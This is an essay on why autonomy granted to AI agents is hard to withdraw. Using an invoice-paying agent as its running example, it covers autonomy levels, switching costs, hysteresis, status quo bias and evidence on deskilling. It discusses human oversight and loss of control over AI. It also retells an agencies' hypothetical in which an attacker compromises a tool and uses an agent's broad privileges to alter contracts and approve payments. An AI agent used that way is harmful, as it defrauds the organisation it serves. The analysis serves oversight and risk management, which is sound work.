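# Why AI autonomy, once granted, is hard to withdraw

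## What is granted AI autonomy, and what would withdrawing it involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending payments, as well as producing text. Organisations that adopt one often let it do a little at first, watch the results, and then let it do more without asking for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that organisations increase an agent's independence in stages and "roll back autonomy and access" in response to failures. This advice works only if organisations can withdraw autonomy they have granted, and there are reasons to think that withdrawing it is harder than granting it.

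Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed products and research in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* and found no full consensus on what an AI agent is. They define an agent by its ability to make plans that suit the context in an environment that is not fully predictable. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include among an agent's attributes its privileges, meaning its permissions to interact with tools, users and other systems. Privileges matter more than planning here because they are what an organisation grants and may later want to withdraw.

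### An agent that pays invoices

A firm that buys from many suppliers, for example, may have a clerk check each emailed invoice against the order, enter the payee and amount, and send the payment through the bank. The firm then buys an AI agent to help. At first the agent reads each invoice and drafts the payment, and the clerk checks the draft and pays. Some months later the firm connects the agent to the bank, so that the agent sends the money once the clerk approves. Later still the firm turns off the approval step. The agent now pays without approval, and the clerk at most reads a log.

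A permission is an action the surrounding software lets the agent perform, such as opening the mailbox, writing to the ledger, or submitting a payment. A default setting is the value the software uses until somebody changes it, for instance "ask before each payment". An autonomy increment is one more action the agent may take without a person approving it first.

By these definitions, connecting the agent to the bank gave it a new permission but no autonomy over payments, because the clerk still decided on each one. The autonomy increment came when the firm turned off approval, which added no new permission. The bank connection did make that increment very easy to grant, because the firm then only had to change a setting. Defaults matter for the same reason, since a vendor that ships its product with approval turned off, or changes the default in an update, grants the increment on behalf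 of every customer who never opens the settings page. The agencies' guidance recommends that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws a similar distinction between agency and autonomy. An agent's agency depends on the tools it can use. Its autonomy is the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. An agent that can use only a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to consult its user has more agency and less autonomy.

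### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user. The last column below applies their levels to the invoice agent.

| Level | Role of the user | What the user can do | The invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The clerk opens an invoice and asks the agent to fill in the payment form |
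| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, edits the agent's work, takes over at any time | The agent drafts payments as invoices arrive; the clerk corrects the drafts and pays |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, perhaps with no means of taking over directly | The agent runs the payment schedule and asks the clerk which suppliers should come first |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages, supplies passwords, signs off consequential actions | The agent pays once the clerk approves |
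| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays alone |

The firm's agent starts at level 1 or 2, depending on whether it waits for the clerk to call on it, then skips level 3, moving to level 4 and finally level 5. The levels are also coarser than the decisions firms make. Suppose the firm lets the agent pay invoices alone up to some limit but still requires the clerk's approval for anything larger. The agent stays at level 4 because it still needs approval for the consequential payments, even though the clerk may no longer see most of the invoices. By raising the limit, a firm can grant several increments of autonomy without changing the agent's level.

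Other scales use some of the same terms differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, includes a scale on which "consultant" is a role of the AI, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is a role of the user. Mitchell and colleagues rank agents by how much of a program's flow the AI model controls, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code. On their scale, the invoice agent could be a multi-step agent both before and after the firm turned off approval, since the same program might be running throughout. The scale suits their argument that risk to people grows as users cede control and that developers should stop short of full autonomy. A scale based on the user's role is more useful for studying withdrawal, because withdrawal would restore that role.

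Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. The running example in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* keeps the model, tools, environment and request (for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI) the same. Changing only how the agent involves the user moves it from level 1 to level 5. If they are right, lowering the level looks technically easy, since the firm can restore the clerk's approval without a new model or retraining. This may be why people assume that they can undo any step. The assumption is sound for the software, which is only one part of how the firm pays its bills.

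### Four acts that people confuse

When people talk of reversing or switching off an AI agent, they may mean any of four acts:

1. Undoing one action. The agent paid the wrong supplier, and the firm gets the money back.
2. Lowering the agent's autonomy. The clerk again approves each payment, or again makes it herself.
3. Replacing the vendor. Another company's agent now pays the invoices alone.
4. Ending AI use for the task. The clerk reads, enters and pays every invoice without an agent.

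Withdrawal here means taking back an increment of the agent's autonomy so that a person again decides or does the work. Evidence about the other acts is only partly relevant, and it can make withdrawal seem easier or harder than it is.

Withdrawing an agent's autonomy over payments means changing who makes future payments, which is different from reversing a payment the agent has already made. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by reversibility, among other things, and to require human approval before actions that are hard to reverse. This sensible precaution limits the harm an increment of autonomy can do. But even if a firm's bank will recall any payment, the firm may have nobody available to approve future ones, and restoring human approval does not recover money already lost.

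Changing vendors can be slow and expensive, and it shows something about how deeply an agent is embedded in a firm's systems. But no person takes the decision back, so a successful change doesn't show that people still could. Ending AI use is closer to withdrawal because it takes back every increment of autonomy at once. However, it also removes the AI's drafting, which the firm may want to keep. A company that can't manage without any AI might still be able to restore an approval step, and in that case its failure would make withdrawal look harder than it is.

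The firm can withdraw autonomy in several ways. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on agents in regulated settings, describes the main design choices. The firm can restore a checkpoint, a fixed step at which a person reviews the payment however good the agent's work appears. It can introduce escalation, which means the agent refers a case to a person when it judges this necessary. It can also revoke the bank connection or "fence" it, which means restricting how the agent may use it, for instance to known suppliers and small sums. The paper treats fencing as the cheaper choice when the firm needs to restrict only particular uses of a tool.

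These forms return different amounts of control, and a firm that announces it has "put a human back in the loop" could have used any of them. A checkpoint gives the clerk back every decision. Fencing gives her back the payments outside the fence. Escalation gives her only the cases that the agent sends, so the agent still determines when she gets to decide. The agencies' guidance warns against this and says that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval.

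### The right to withdraw and the ability to do so

*Formal* control over an agent comes from contracts, settings and credentials. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper about agents that act inside a person's existing accounts, sets a demanding standard for it. The account holder should be able to authorise one task without authorising another, and to end the agent's authority without closing the account. Ending that authority should cancel the agent's active credentials, stop any pending automated actions and trigger any applicable duties to delete data.

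Suppose the invoice firm has all of this and it works. A manager can withdraw the agent's autonomy in under a minute by restoring the approval step. But invoices will still arrive the next morning, and someone who knows the suppliers will have to check each one before it falls due. If the clerk has left and nobody learned the job from her, the firm will stop paying its bills, and the manager will most likely turn the agent back on within hours.

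Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an off-switch may not be enough. An organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI system and its physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it lacks a workable alternative. They want people to ask whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", rather than whether a nominal right to withdraw it survives.

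They treat the capacity to intervene as depending on six factors. People must be able to locate the relevant process, observe what it does, and isolate or interrupt it, and somebody must have effective authority to act. The other two factors are how much important functions depend on the system and whether the organisation has an independent fallback, meaning a way of doing the work without the agent that it keeps ready for use. The invoice firm does well on finding, watching and stopping the agent, and its manager has the authority to act. It fails on dependence and fallback, and no contract with the vendor can fix either.

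Sienicki and Sienicki offer a conceptual analysis of threats to civilisation, with no measurements of how firms fare. They decline to specify how the six factors combine. They also say that dependence need not end in a loss of control, since independent fallback systems, staff who retain their expertise and tested transition procedures can all make interruption easier. The paper therefore offers a good test but leaves open how often organisations would fail it. The practical ability to withdraw autonomy is surely also a matter of degree. A firm that needs two days to put a clerk back on approvals has the same formal right as one that needs six months to hire and train a clerk, but it can act on that right much sooner.

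### Why a later review may come too late

A firm that grants an AI agent autonomy in steps judges each step on its own merits. For example, it might stop requiring a clerk to approve the agent's payments because the clerk has rejected few of them, the errors were small, and the change would save a measurable number of hours. These are sound reasons, but the firm usually also assumes that it will reverse the step if it turns out badly. This makes each step look safer, because the harm from a mistake seems limited to what the agent can do before the next review. If the firm has become less able to reverse the step in the meantime, the step was riskier than anyone recognized when they approved it, and the firm may find a problem at the review that it can no longer fix.

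Sienicki and Sienicki observe that individually reasonable delegations can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge and revise decisions. The difficulty resembles, on a smaller scale, Collingridge's dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change before its effects are known.

Firms have good reason to expect that they will need such reviews. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that organisations have always delegated a great deal to trusted insiders, but within a system of professional responsibility, career incentives and penalties that does not carry over to software. It proposes that an agent's authority should remain justified by current evidence, operating conditions, policy and tolerance for risk, and so should be able to move down as well as up. Feng and colleagues propose a more static scheme,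 in which an outside body certifies the highest level at which an agent may operate and the developer has to renew the certificate when the agent's specifications or operating environment change. Either scheme could show the invoice firm that its agent should no longer pay invoices alone, but neither would by itself provide a clerk who could take over.

The agencies' guidance contains a hypothetical case that closely resembles the invoice agent. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals, gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it is first deployed. Over time, other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies present the case as a warning about excessive privileges, and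 it is a convincing one. The case also suggests that by the time the organisation discovers the breach and wants to withdraw the agent's authority, it must deal with everything that now depends on the agent's work.

The fact that a firm leaves an increment of autonomy in place proves little on its own, since the agent may simply be good at paying invoices. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings a user's intervention could make the result worse than if the agent had acted alone. The troubling case is a firm that has a reason to withdraw the autonomy but cannot do so at an acceptable cost.

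Three mechanisms might bring a firm to that point. The first is dependence, where a person or organisation can no longer do the work acceptably without the agent, together with workflow lock-in, the difficulty of leaving once staffing, procedures and software have been rebuilt around it. The second is integration. Other companies write software that relies on the agent's permissions, so withdrawing them in one place may break something in another. The third is competition, if rivals quickly match each increase in autonomy that a company grants but don't follow when the company reverses it.

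## Why does withdrawal need a stronger case than the original grant?

A firm can often grant an AI agent more autonomy by changing a setting, but it may have to hire people and rebuild procedures to take that autonomy back. This difference in cost is enough to make a sensible firm keep an agent running under conditions in which it would not have started it.

### Two thresholds for one permission

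Suppose that letting the invoice agent pay without approval saves the firm $40,000 a month, mostly in wages. The firm must weigh this saving against the expected harm, *h*, which is the average monthly loss from wrong or fraudulent payments beyond those the clerk would have let through. A one-in-a-hundred chance each month of losing $2 million adds $20,000 to *h*. Turning off approval costs nothing, so the firm gains from it whenever *h* is below the grant threshold of $40,000.

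A year later the clerk has left and the firm has reorganised its work around the agent. Withdrawal would now cost 600 once, for rehiring and rebuilding, and the firm would again forgo the saving of 40 a month. In return it would avoid *h*. If the firm looks 24 months ahead and doesn't discount later months, withdrawal pays only if

24(*h* − 40) > 600, which means *h* > 65.

The withdrawal threshold is therefore 65. The gap of 25 between the thresholds is simply the 600 spread over 24 months.

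Suppose *h* was 30 when the firm turned off approval, and has since risen to 50 because forgers have learned to imitate its suppliers' invoices. The firm would not grant the agent autonomy at 50. But withdrawing it would cost 600 and gain only 10 a month, or 240 over two years, so the firm lets the agent keep it. It would do the same at any level of harm between 40 and 65.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the firm looks. Spread over 12 months, the 600 comes to 50 a month, which raises the withdrawal threshold to 90. A manager who must justify all spending within one annual budget will therefore put up with much more harm than one who plans for five years. The grant threshold stays at 40 over any period, because granting autonomy has no upfront cost to recover.

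Competition can raise the withdrawal threshold further. If rivals keep the feature and the firm would lose 10 a month in sales without it, the monthly cost of withdrawal rises to 50. The initial 600, spread over 24 months, adds another 25 a month, so the threshold becomes 75.

| Months the firm looks ahead | Withdrawal threshold | Withdrawal threshold if the firm also loses 10 a month in sales |
|---|---|---|
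| 12 | 90 | 100 |
| 24 | 65 | 75 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 |

A firm that foresaw this would be more careful about granting autonomy in the first place. If it thought there was a one-in-five chance of having to pay the 600 later, it would add 120 to the cost of granting autonomy, or 5 a month over 24 months, and would grant it only if *h* were below about 35. People who assume they can undo any step are treating the 600 as zero.

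### Why uncertainty makes firms wait

So far we have assumed that the firm knows what *h* will be. In practice harm may rise or fall, which gives the firm another reason to delay withdrawal.

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, gave the standard analysis of when a firm should enter or leave a market if the price of its product moves at random. He treated an idle firm and an active firm as call options on each other. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. An idle firm can pay the entry cost to become active, and an active firm can pay the exit cost to become idle, but either may do better to wait until it knows more.

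Dixit's solution is a pair of trigger prices. The price that induces a firm to enter is higher than its variable cost plus the interest on the entry cost. The price that induces it to leave is lower than its variable cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the two, an active firm stays in and an inactive one stays out. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that an effect outlasts its cause. In Dixit's numerical solutions, hysteresis was significant even when sunk costs, the costs a firm can't recover, were small. Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses.

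The invoice firm can face the same choice. Suppose *h* has reached 70, which is above the withdrawal threshold of 65, but the vendor has promised an update in three months. The firm thinks the update is equally likely to cut *h* to 20 or leave it at 70. Waiting costs the firm 30 a month, or 90 in all, but gives it an even chance of never paying the 600, which is worth 300 on average. So the firm should wait. Withdrawing at once would be better only if *h* exceeded 140.

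This reasoning holds only while the firm has good reason to expect an improvement. If the forgers have found a trick that no update will stop, waiting costs 30 a month and gains nothing. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a theoretical paper that extends this kind of analysis, supports the distinction. It shows that larger sunk costs tend to widen the range in which firms stay put, but that well-entrenched firms become more likely to leave when shocks last longer. It also finds that the effect of greater volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty. AI vendors update their products often, so a firm can usually find a reason to wait a few more months. After two or three updates have failed to help, it should stop assuming even odds for the next one.

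### Where the switching cost comes from

The 600 is a switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) reviews the economics of such costs, mainly for buyers who would find it expensive to change sellers. Much of its reasoning also applies to withdrawal, with the clerk in place of the alternative seller. A buyer with high switching costs responds less to changes in efficiency, and its present seller can charge more. Sellers know this and compete hard for the first sale, often with low introductory prices that they later raise.

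The invoice firm's original saving of 40 may therefore have depended on a price that the vendor never intended to keep. Because going back to the clerk costs 600, the vendor can charge up to 25 a month more than it could if going back were free, unless another vendor offers a cheaper agent. But a higher fee reduces what the agent saves, so if the fee rises by 10 a month, the grant threshold falls to 30 and the withdrawal threshold to 55. A vendor that raises its fee too far could drive the firm back to its clerk, which fits Farrell and Klemperer's remark that lock-in is seldom absolute.

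Switching costs also grow over time, as staff leave or lose their skills and the firm rebuilds its procedures. In the week after the firm turned off approval, the clerk was still at her desk and going back might have cost 50, which would have put the withdrawal threshold at about 42.

It may grow across a whole market too. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. If one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and small inducements to individual drivers no longer change the outcome. This is path dependence, in which early and perhaps accidental choices shape what people can choose later.

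In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) models two new technologies, A and B, each of which becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Half the adopters start out preferring A and half B, and each chooses once, in random order. Suppose those who prefer B value it at 10 more than A, and each adoption adds 1 to a technology's value. Once A is more than 10 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and B never recovers. This can happen even if B would have been better in the long run. Arthur adds that standard taxes or subsidies can't easily move an economy off such a path.

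Something similar could happen to invoice work if each firm that adopts an agent leaves fewer trained clerks and bookkeeping services for the others. If this raised the cost of withdrawal from 600 to 900, the threshold over 24 months would be 77.5. However, Arthur's adopters are choosing between new technologies for the first time, so his model doesn't show that firms that already have an agent will face rising costs.

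### Is lock-in a mistake?

The best-known examples of harmful lock-in are disputed. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists often go from showing that a path is hard to leave to claiming that it was a mistake. Such a path may still be the best one, or it may have been the best choice given what people knew at the time, even if they later regret it. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that there was a remediable error only when people could have known of a better path and had a feasible way to take it.

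Liebowitz and Margolis apply this to two famous stories. One is that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the rival Dvorak layout is much better. The economic historian Paul David had repeated a claim that typists who retrained on Dvorak recovered the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the case highly problematic, based on their own earlier research. The other is that the VHS videotape format beat a superior rival, Sony's Betamax, because of an early lead. By their account, Betamax had the early lead, since Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS machines that could record for four hours went on sale in the summer of 1977 and were outselling Betamax within months. Defenders of path dependence reject their version of these histories, but the videotape example shows that an early lead can disappear quickly when customers care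 enough about a difference.

On this view, the invoice firm is making no mistake today by keeping its agent at *h* = 50, because going back would mean paying 600 to gain 240. Liebowitz and Margolis make the same point about a factory that keeps using old equipment because running it costs less than buying and running something better. If the invoice firm made a mistake, it did so on the day it turned off approval, when it could have asked what going back would cost.

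This argument is persuasive for a firm that bears all the costs and harms itself. A gap between the two thresholds therefore does not prove that the firm is irrational. But the argument offers little reassurance to a manager who approved the agent because the firm could withdraw it at the first sign that harm exceeded the saving. By the firm's own reckoning, it will wait until harm is well above the saving.

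### Status quo bias

Managers may keep an agent even when they would benefit from withdrawing it, because people tend to stick with an existing arrangement simply because it exists. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) tested this tendency on 486 students. In one question, some students imagined inheriting a sum of money and chose among four investments. Others saw the same options but were told that much of the inheritance was already in one of them and that moving it would cost almost nothing. Across a range of such questions, students chose an option more often when it was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser calculate that an effect of this size would turn an otherwise tied two-candidate election into a 59 to 41 win for the incumbent. A later replication, *Revisiting status quo bias*, ran two pre-registered experiments with 311 and 316 American participants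 and found strong support for the bias in three of the four scenarios it repeated.

These choices were hypothetical, with nothing at stake, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at the health plans of Harvard employees. An earlier study had found that only about 3% changed plan each year. Employees might simply have liked their plans, so the two researchers compared long-standing members with new enrollees of the same age, who had no existing plan to stick with. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of employees who had enrolled before 1980 were in the standard Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan, compared with 22.7% of new enrollees.

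The comparison helps separate bias from preference, but it doesn't fully exclude real drawbacks to switching, since moving to one of the newer plans could have meant changing doctors. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's pension data, university staff could change how they split future contributions between bonds and shares at no charge, yet fewer than 2.5% did so in a given year, so a switching fee can't explain why they kept the same split. But new and old participants mostly chose similar splits, so these data are weaker evidence that the old participants were keeping a split they would no longer choose.

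Several of the causes that Samuelson and Zeckhauser discuss would affect a manager considering withdrawal. People give more weight to losses than to equal gains, and they regret harm from a change more than harm from leaving things alone. They also stick to past decisions to protect their reputations. If the manager brings back the clerk and she misses a large payment, everyone will know the manager made the change. People are less likely to blame anyone in particular for the agent's regular errors.

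A firm could tell this bias from a real switching cost by removing the cost and seeing whether the decision changes. If a parent company offered to pay the 600 and the managers still kept the agent at *h* = 50, the cost could not be their reason. A cheaper check borrows from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who wonder what savers would do if the pension fund compared the possible splits without identifying their current one. The firm could describe both arrangements, including every cost, to someone who had no part in the original decision, without saying which was in use. If that person would pay to change and the responsible managers would not, the managers are probably biased.

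### Would the firm grant it today?

At *h* = 20, the invoice firm gains 20 a month from the agent's autonomy and would keep it even if withdrawal were free. So a firm isn't necessarily trapped just because it leaves a permission in place.

A better test is whether the organisation would grant the increment today if there were no switching cost. The invoice firm can imagine that a trained clerk is available tomorrow and that the old procedures still work. If *h* is below 40, it would grant the autonomy again, and the agent has stayed because it is useful. At *h* = 50 it would not, and the cost of going back explains why the agent is still there. At *h* = 100, with a 24-month horizon and no improvement expected, the switching cost no longer fully explains why the agent remains, and the firm should look for bias, an unrealistically short horizon or pressure from competitors.

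When a firm asks whether it would grant the agent autonomy today, it should use today's figures. If it now handles more invoices and the agent saves 60 a month, it would grant autonomy despite a harm of 50, though it would have refused at the start. A firm that would lose 10 a month in sales to rivals without autonomy would grant it today at any harm below 50. It may then want autonomy only because its rivals have it, and it should record this with its answer.

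When an increment fails the test but is too expensive to withdraw completely, the firm may have a smaller remedy. Suppose it could limit the agent to known suppliers for a one-off cost of 60, and that this would reduce the saving by 10 a month and the harm by 20 a month. Over 24 months the firm would gain 180 after the one-off cost, so it should impose the limit at *h* = 50 even though a full return to the clerk would lose money.

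### When outsiders bear part of the harm

Both thresholds rise if the firm doesn't bear all of *h*. Suppose half the harm falls on others, such as suppliers who get paid late or people whose bank details the agent leaks. A firm that counts only its own losses will grant the autonomy whenever *h* is below 80 (its own half is below 40). Over 24 months, it will withdraw the autonomy only when *h* exceeds 130 (its own half exceeds 65).

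If everyone's losses counted, the thresholds would still be 40 and 65. So when total harm is between 65 and 130, withdrawal would produce a net gain overall but a net loss for the firm that pays for it. At *h* = 100, the overall gain over two years would be 840 after subtracting the 600 cost, while the firm would lose 360. Liebowitz and Margolis's defence of staying put is much weaker here, because it depends partly on decision-makers facing the consequences of their choices.

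Asking whether the firm would grant the autonomy today can also mislead. At *h* = 70 the firm could honestly answer yes, because it saves 40 and bears only 35 of the harm, even though the total harm exceeds the savings. The test therefore has to include harm to outsiders, and somebody other than the firm may need to estimate it. If the law made the firm compensate outsiders in full, its thresholds would return to 40 and 65. The gap of 25 would remain, because compensation would not make it cheaper to replace the clerk.

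## How do people and organisations come to depend on an AI agent?

The invoice firm's cost of going back to a clerk grew twelvefold within a year, though the firm never decided to depend on its agent.

A person who hands work to an agent may lose the skill to do it, or may keep the skill but stop wanting to use it. An organisation can become dependent even if its staff are as skilled and willing as before, because it may have taken on more work than they could do without the agent.

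### A model of skill and delegation

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who faces many similar tasks and delegates some of them to an AI. The model tracks the person's skill, θ, and the share of tasks they delegate, *p*, over time. Both range from 0 to 1, and a skill of 1 means the best possible work. The AI's skill, θₐ, is fixed.

Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation:

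dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

The left-hand side is the rate at which skill changes. The first term in the square brackets is the gain from practice, which is larger when the person does more of the tasks and has more left to learn. The second term is the loss from disuse, which is larger when the person delegates more and has more skill to lose, and Δ sets its strength. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

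Delegation rises whenever the AI outperforms the person:

d*p*/dt = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here (1 − θ)² is the person's expected error and (1 − θₐ)² is the AI's. The person delegates more when their own expected error is larger, which makes the bracket positive, and less when the AI's is larger. κ sets how quickly people adjust.

These equations have two stable outcomes. The person either reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or loses all skill and delegates everything. A saddle point lies between them, where the person's skill and the share delegated stay constant, but almost any small disturbance leads to one of the two outcomes. At the saddle point, the person's skill equals the AI's, and the share delegated is (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

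In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, the AI's skill is 0.5 and Δ is 2. The saddle is then at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation level of 0.5/1.5, or one third. Suppose a person with a skill of 0.5 delegates 40% of the tasks. The practice term is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the decay term is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, so skill falls. The AI now does better than the person, who delegates more and practises less, so skill keeps falling. If the same person delegated 25%, the practice term would be 0.375 and the decay term 0.25, so skill would rise above the AI's and delegation would fall.

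Skill falls all the way to zero only when the person responds to the AI's better performance by delegating more. If delegation were held at 40%, skill would settle at about 0.43.

A curve through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to each outcome. It slopes upwards, so people with more skill can delegate more before they start to decline, but heavy enough delegation eventually erodes even high skill. Better AI moves the curve down, so more starting points lead to low skill. With the default AI, a person who starts with a skill of 0.5 and delegates a fifth of the tasks ends up highly skilled. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation level of one ninth, and the same person drifts towards no skill.

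A person may have no reason to notice this at first. Someone with a skill of 0.4 who delegates 30% of the tasks to the default AI has an average error of about 0.33, compared with 0.36 working alone. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse than if they had never used it. They assume that people who practise alone eventually become perfect. A clerk who misreads one invoice in a hundred, however long she practises, might never overtake a good agent, and her firm could be better off delegating. The mechanism that makes her dependent doesn't rely on that assumption.

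Huang and Vishnoi say their model is uncalibrated and describes only qualitative patterns, so the figure of one third can't be used to judge how much a real clerk can safely delegate. The two outcomes appear in most of the variations they try, sometimes in a milder form. For example, if people learn from reading the AI's output, their skill in the low-skill outcome stays above zero. In the default case, it would be about 0.17 if this learning were half as strong as skill decay.

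### What happens to skill when the help stops

The most direct evidence about working professionals comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study. Four centres in Poland introduced software that helps doctors detect adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The study compared only procedures done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648).

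A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, but the study was observational. According to the review, a change in the mix of patients, a seasonal effect or some other trend could explain part of the fall, because nobody randomly assigned doctors or procedures to the two periods.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's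 rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

This trial also lacked a control group, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The two studies used different measures, but the Norwegian result suggests that a loss that large is unlikely to be universal among experienced doctors, though a smaller one is possible. It may matter that the software did not improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people delegate more only when the AI outperforms them, so these doctors would have had little reason to start relying on it.

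Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing different periods, although the trials so far have been short. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had always worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

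The first experiment was flawed because Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant could avoid exclusion by copying the chatbot's answers. In a second experiment, they screened everyone with a test beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to 71% against 77%. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

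In the second experiment, 61% of those with the chatbot said they had mainly used it to get answers. This group solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without a chatbot. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers might have done worse anyway. The sessions also lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody lost pay for a wrong answer. A clerk responsible for a firm's money would probably try harder. Still, the experiments show that people can do worse and give up sooner after AI help ends.

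A firm that restores manual work may have to hire someone new, and that person may have learned the job with an AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this kind of learning with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that most of them would have had to learn as they went. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but this group was not significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI developer where Tamkin works, those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who had not averaged 67%.

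The largest gap was on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code fails. This is worrying for withdrawal because a person who takes over from an agent has to recognise its mistakes. However, Shen and Tamkin found three ways of using the assistant that were associated with average scores of 65% or more, such as asking it only about concepts or having it explain the code it wrote. Programmers who used it in the other three ways averaged 39% or less. As in the fractions experiment, these groups were self-selected. The trial also measured skills that people failed to gain, so it doesn't show whether an experienced programmer would lose skills they already had.

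None of these studies followed people long enough to see whether they approach either outcome in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. People probably learn less when an AI gives them the answers, but how much skill an experienced worker loses over several years is still unknown.

People can also regain lost skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, a person who stops delegating recovers, but slowly at first. Reaching a skill of 0.5 takes more than twice as long from 0.05 as from 0.25. This is probably too pessimistic for experienced people, because the equations treat relearning like learning for the first time. In a theoretical paper, *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) accept the long-standing finding that people relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it, but argue that the delay still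 matters because the work suffers in the meantime. Just after a fraud, for example, the invoice firm's clerk might need only two weeks to relearn how to spot forged invoices, but her checks would be less reliable during those weeks.

### Reluctance to work without AI

People may also refuse to work without AI even when they still can. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, encountered this in a study of how much AI speeds up programmers. The study began in August 2025 with 57 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. They submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. It paid the developers $50 an hour.

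Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that an AI could finish in two. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. One developer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

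METR attributes the problem mainly to developers expecting AI to speed them up more than before. It believes that paying less than the $150 an hour it paid in an earlier study also contributed. The study therefore shows reluctance rather than lost ability. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and METR did not find that they had forgotten how to program.

On the tasks they did submit, AI made less difference than their reluctance might suggest. Developers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Even so, the results suggest that many of these developers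 could still do a fair amount of their work without AI at a tolerable speed.

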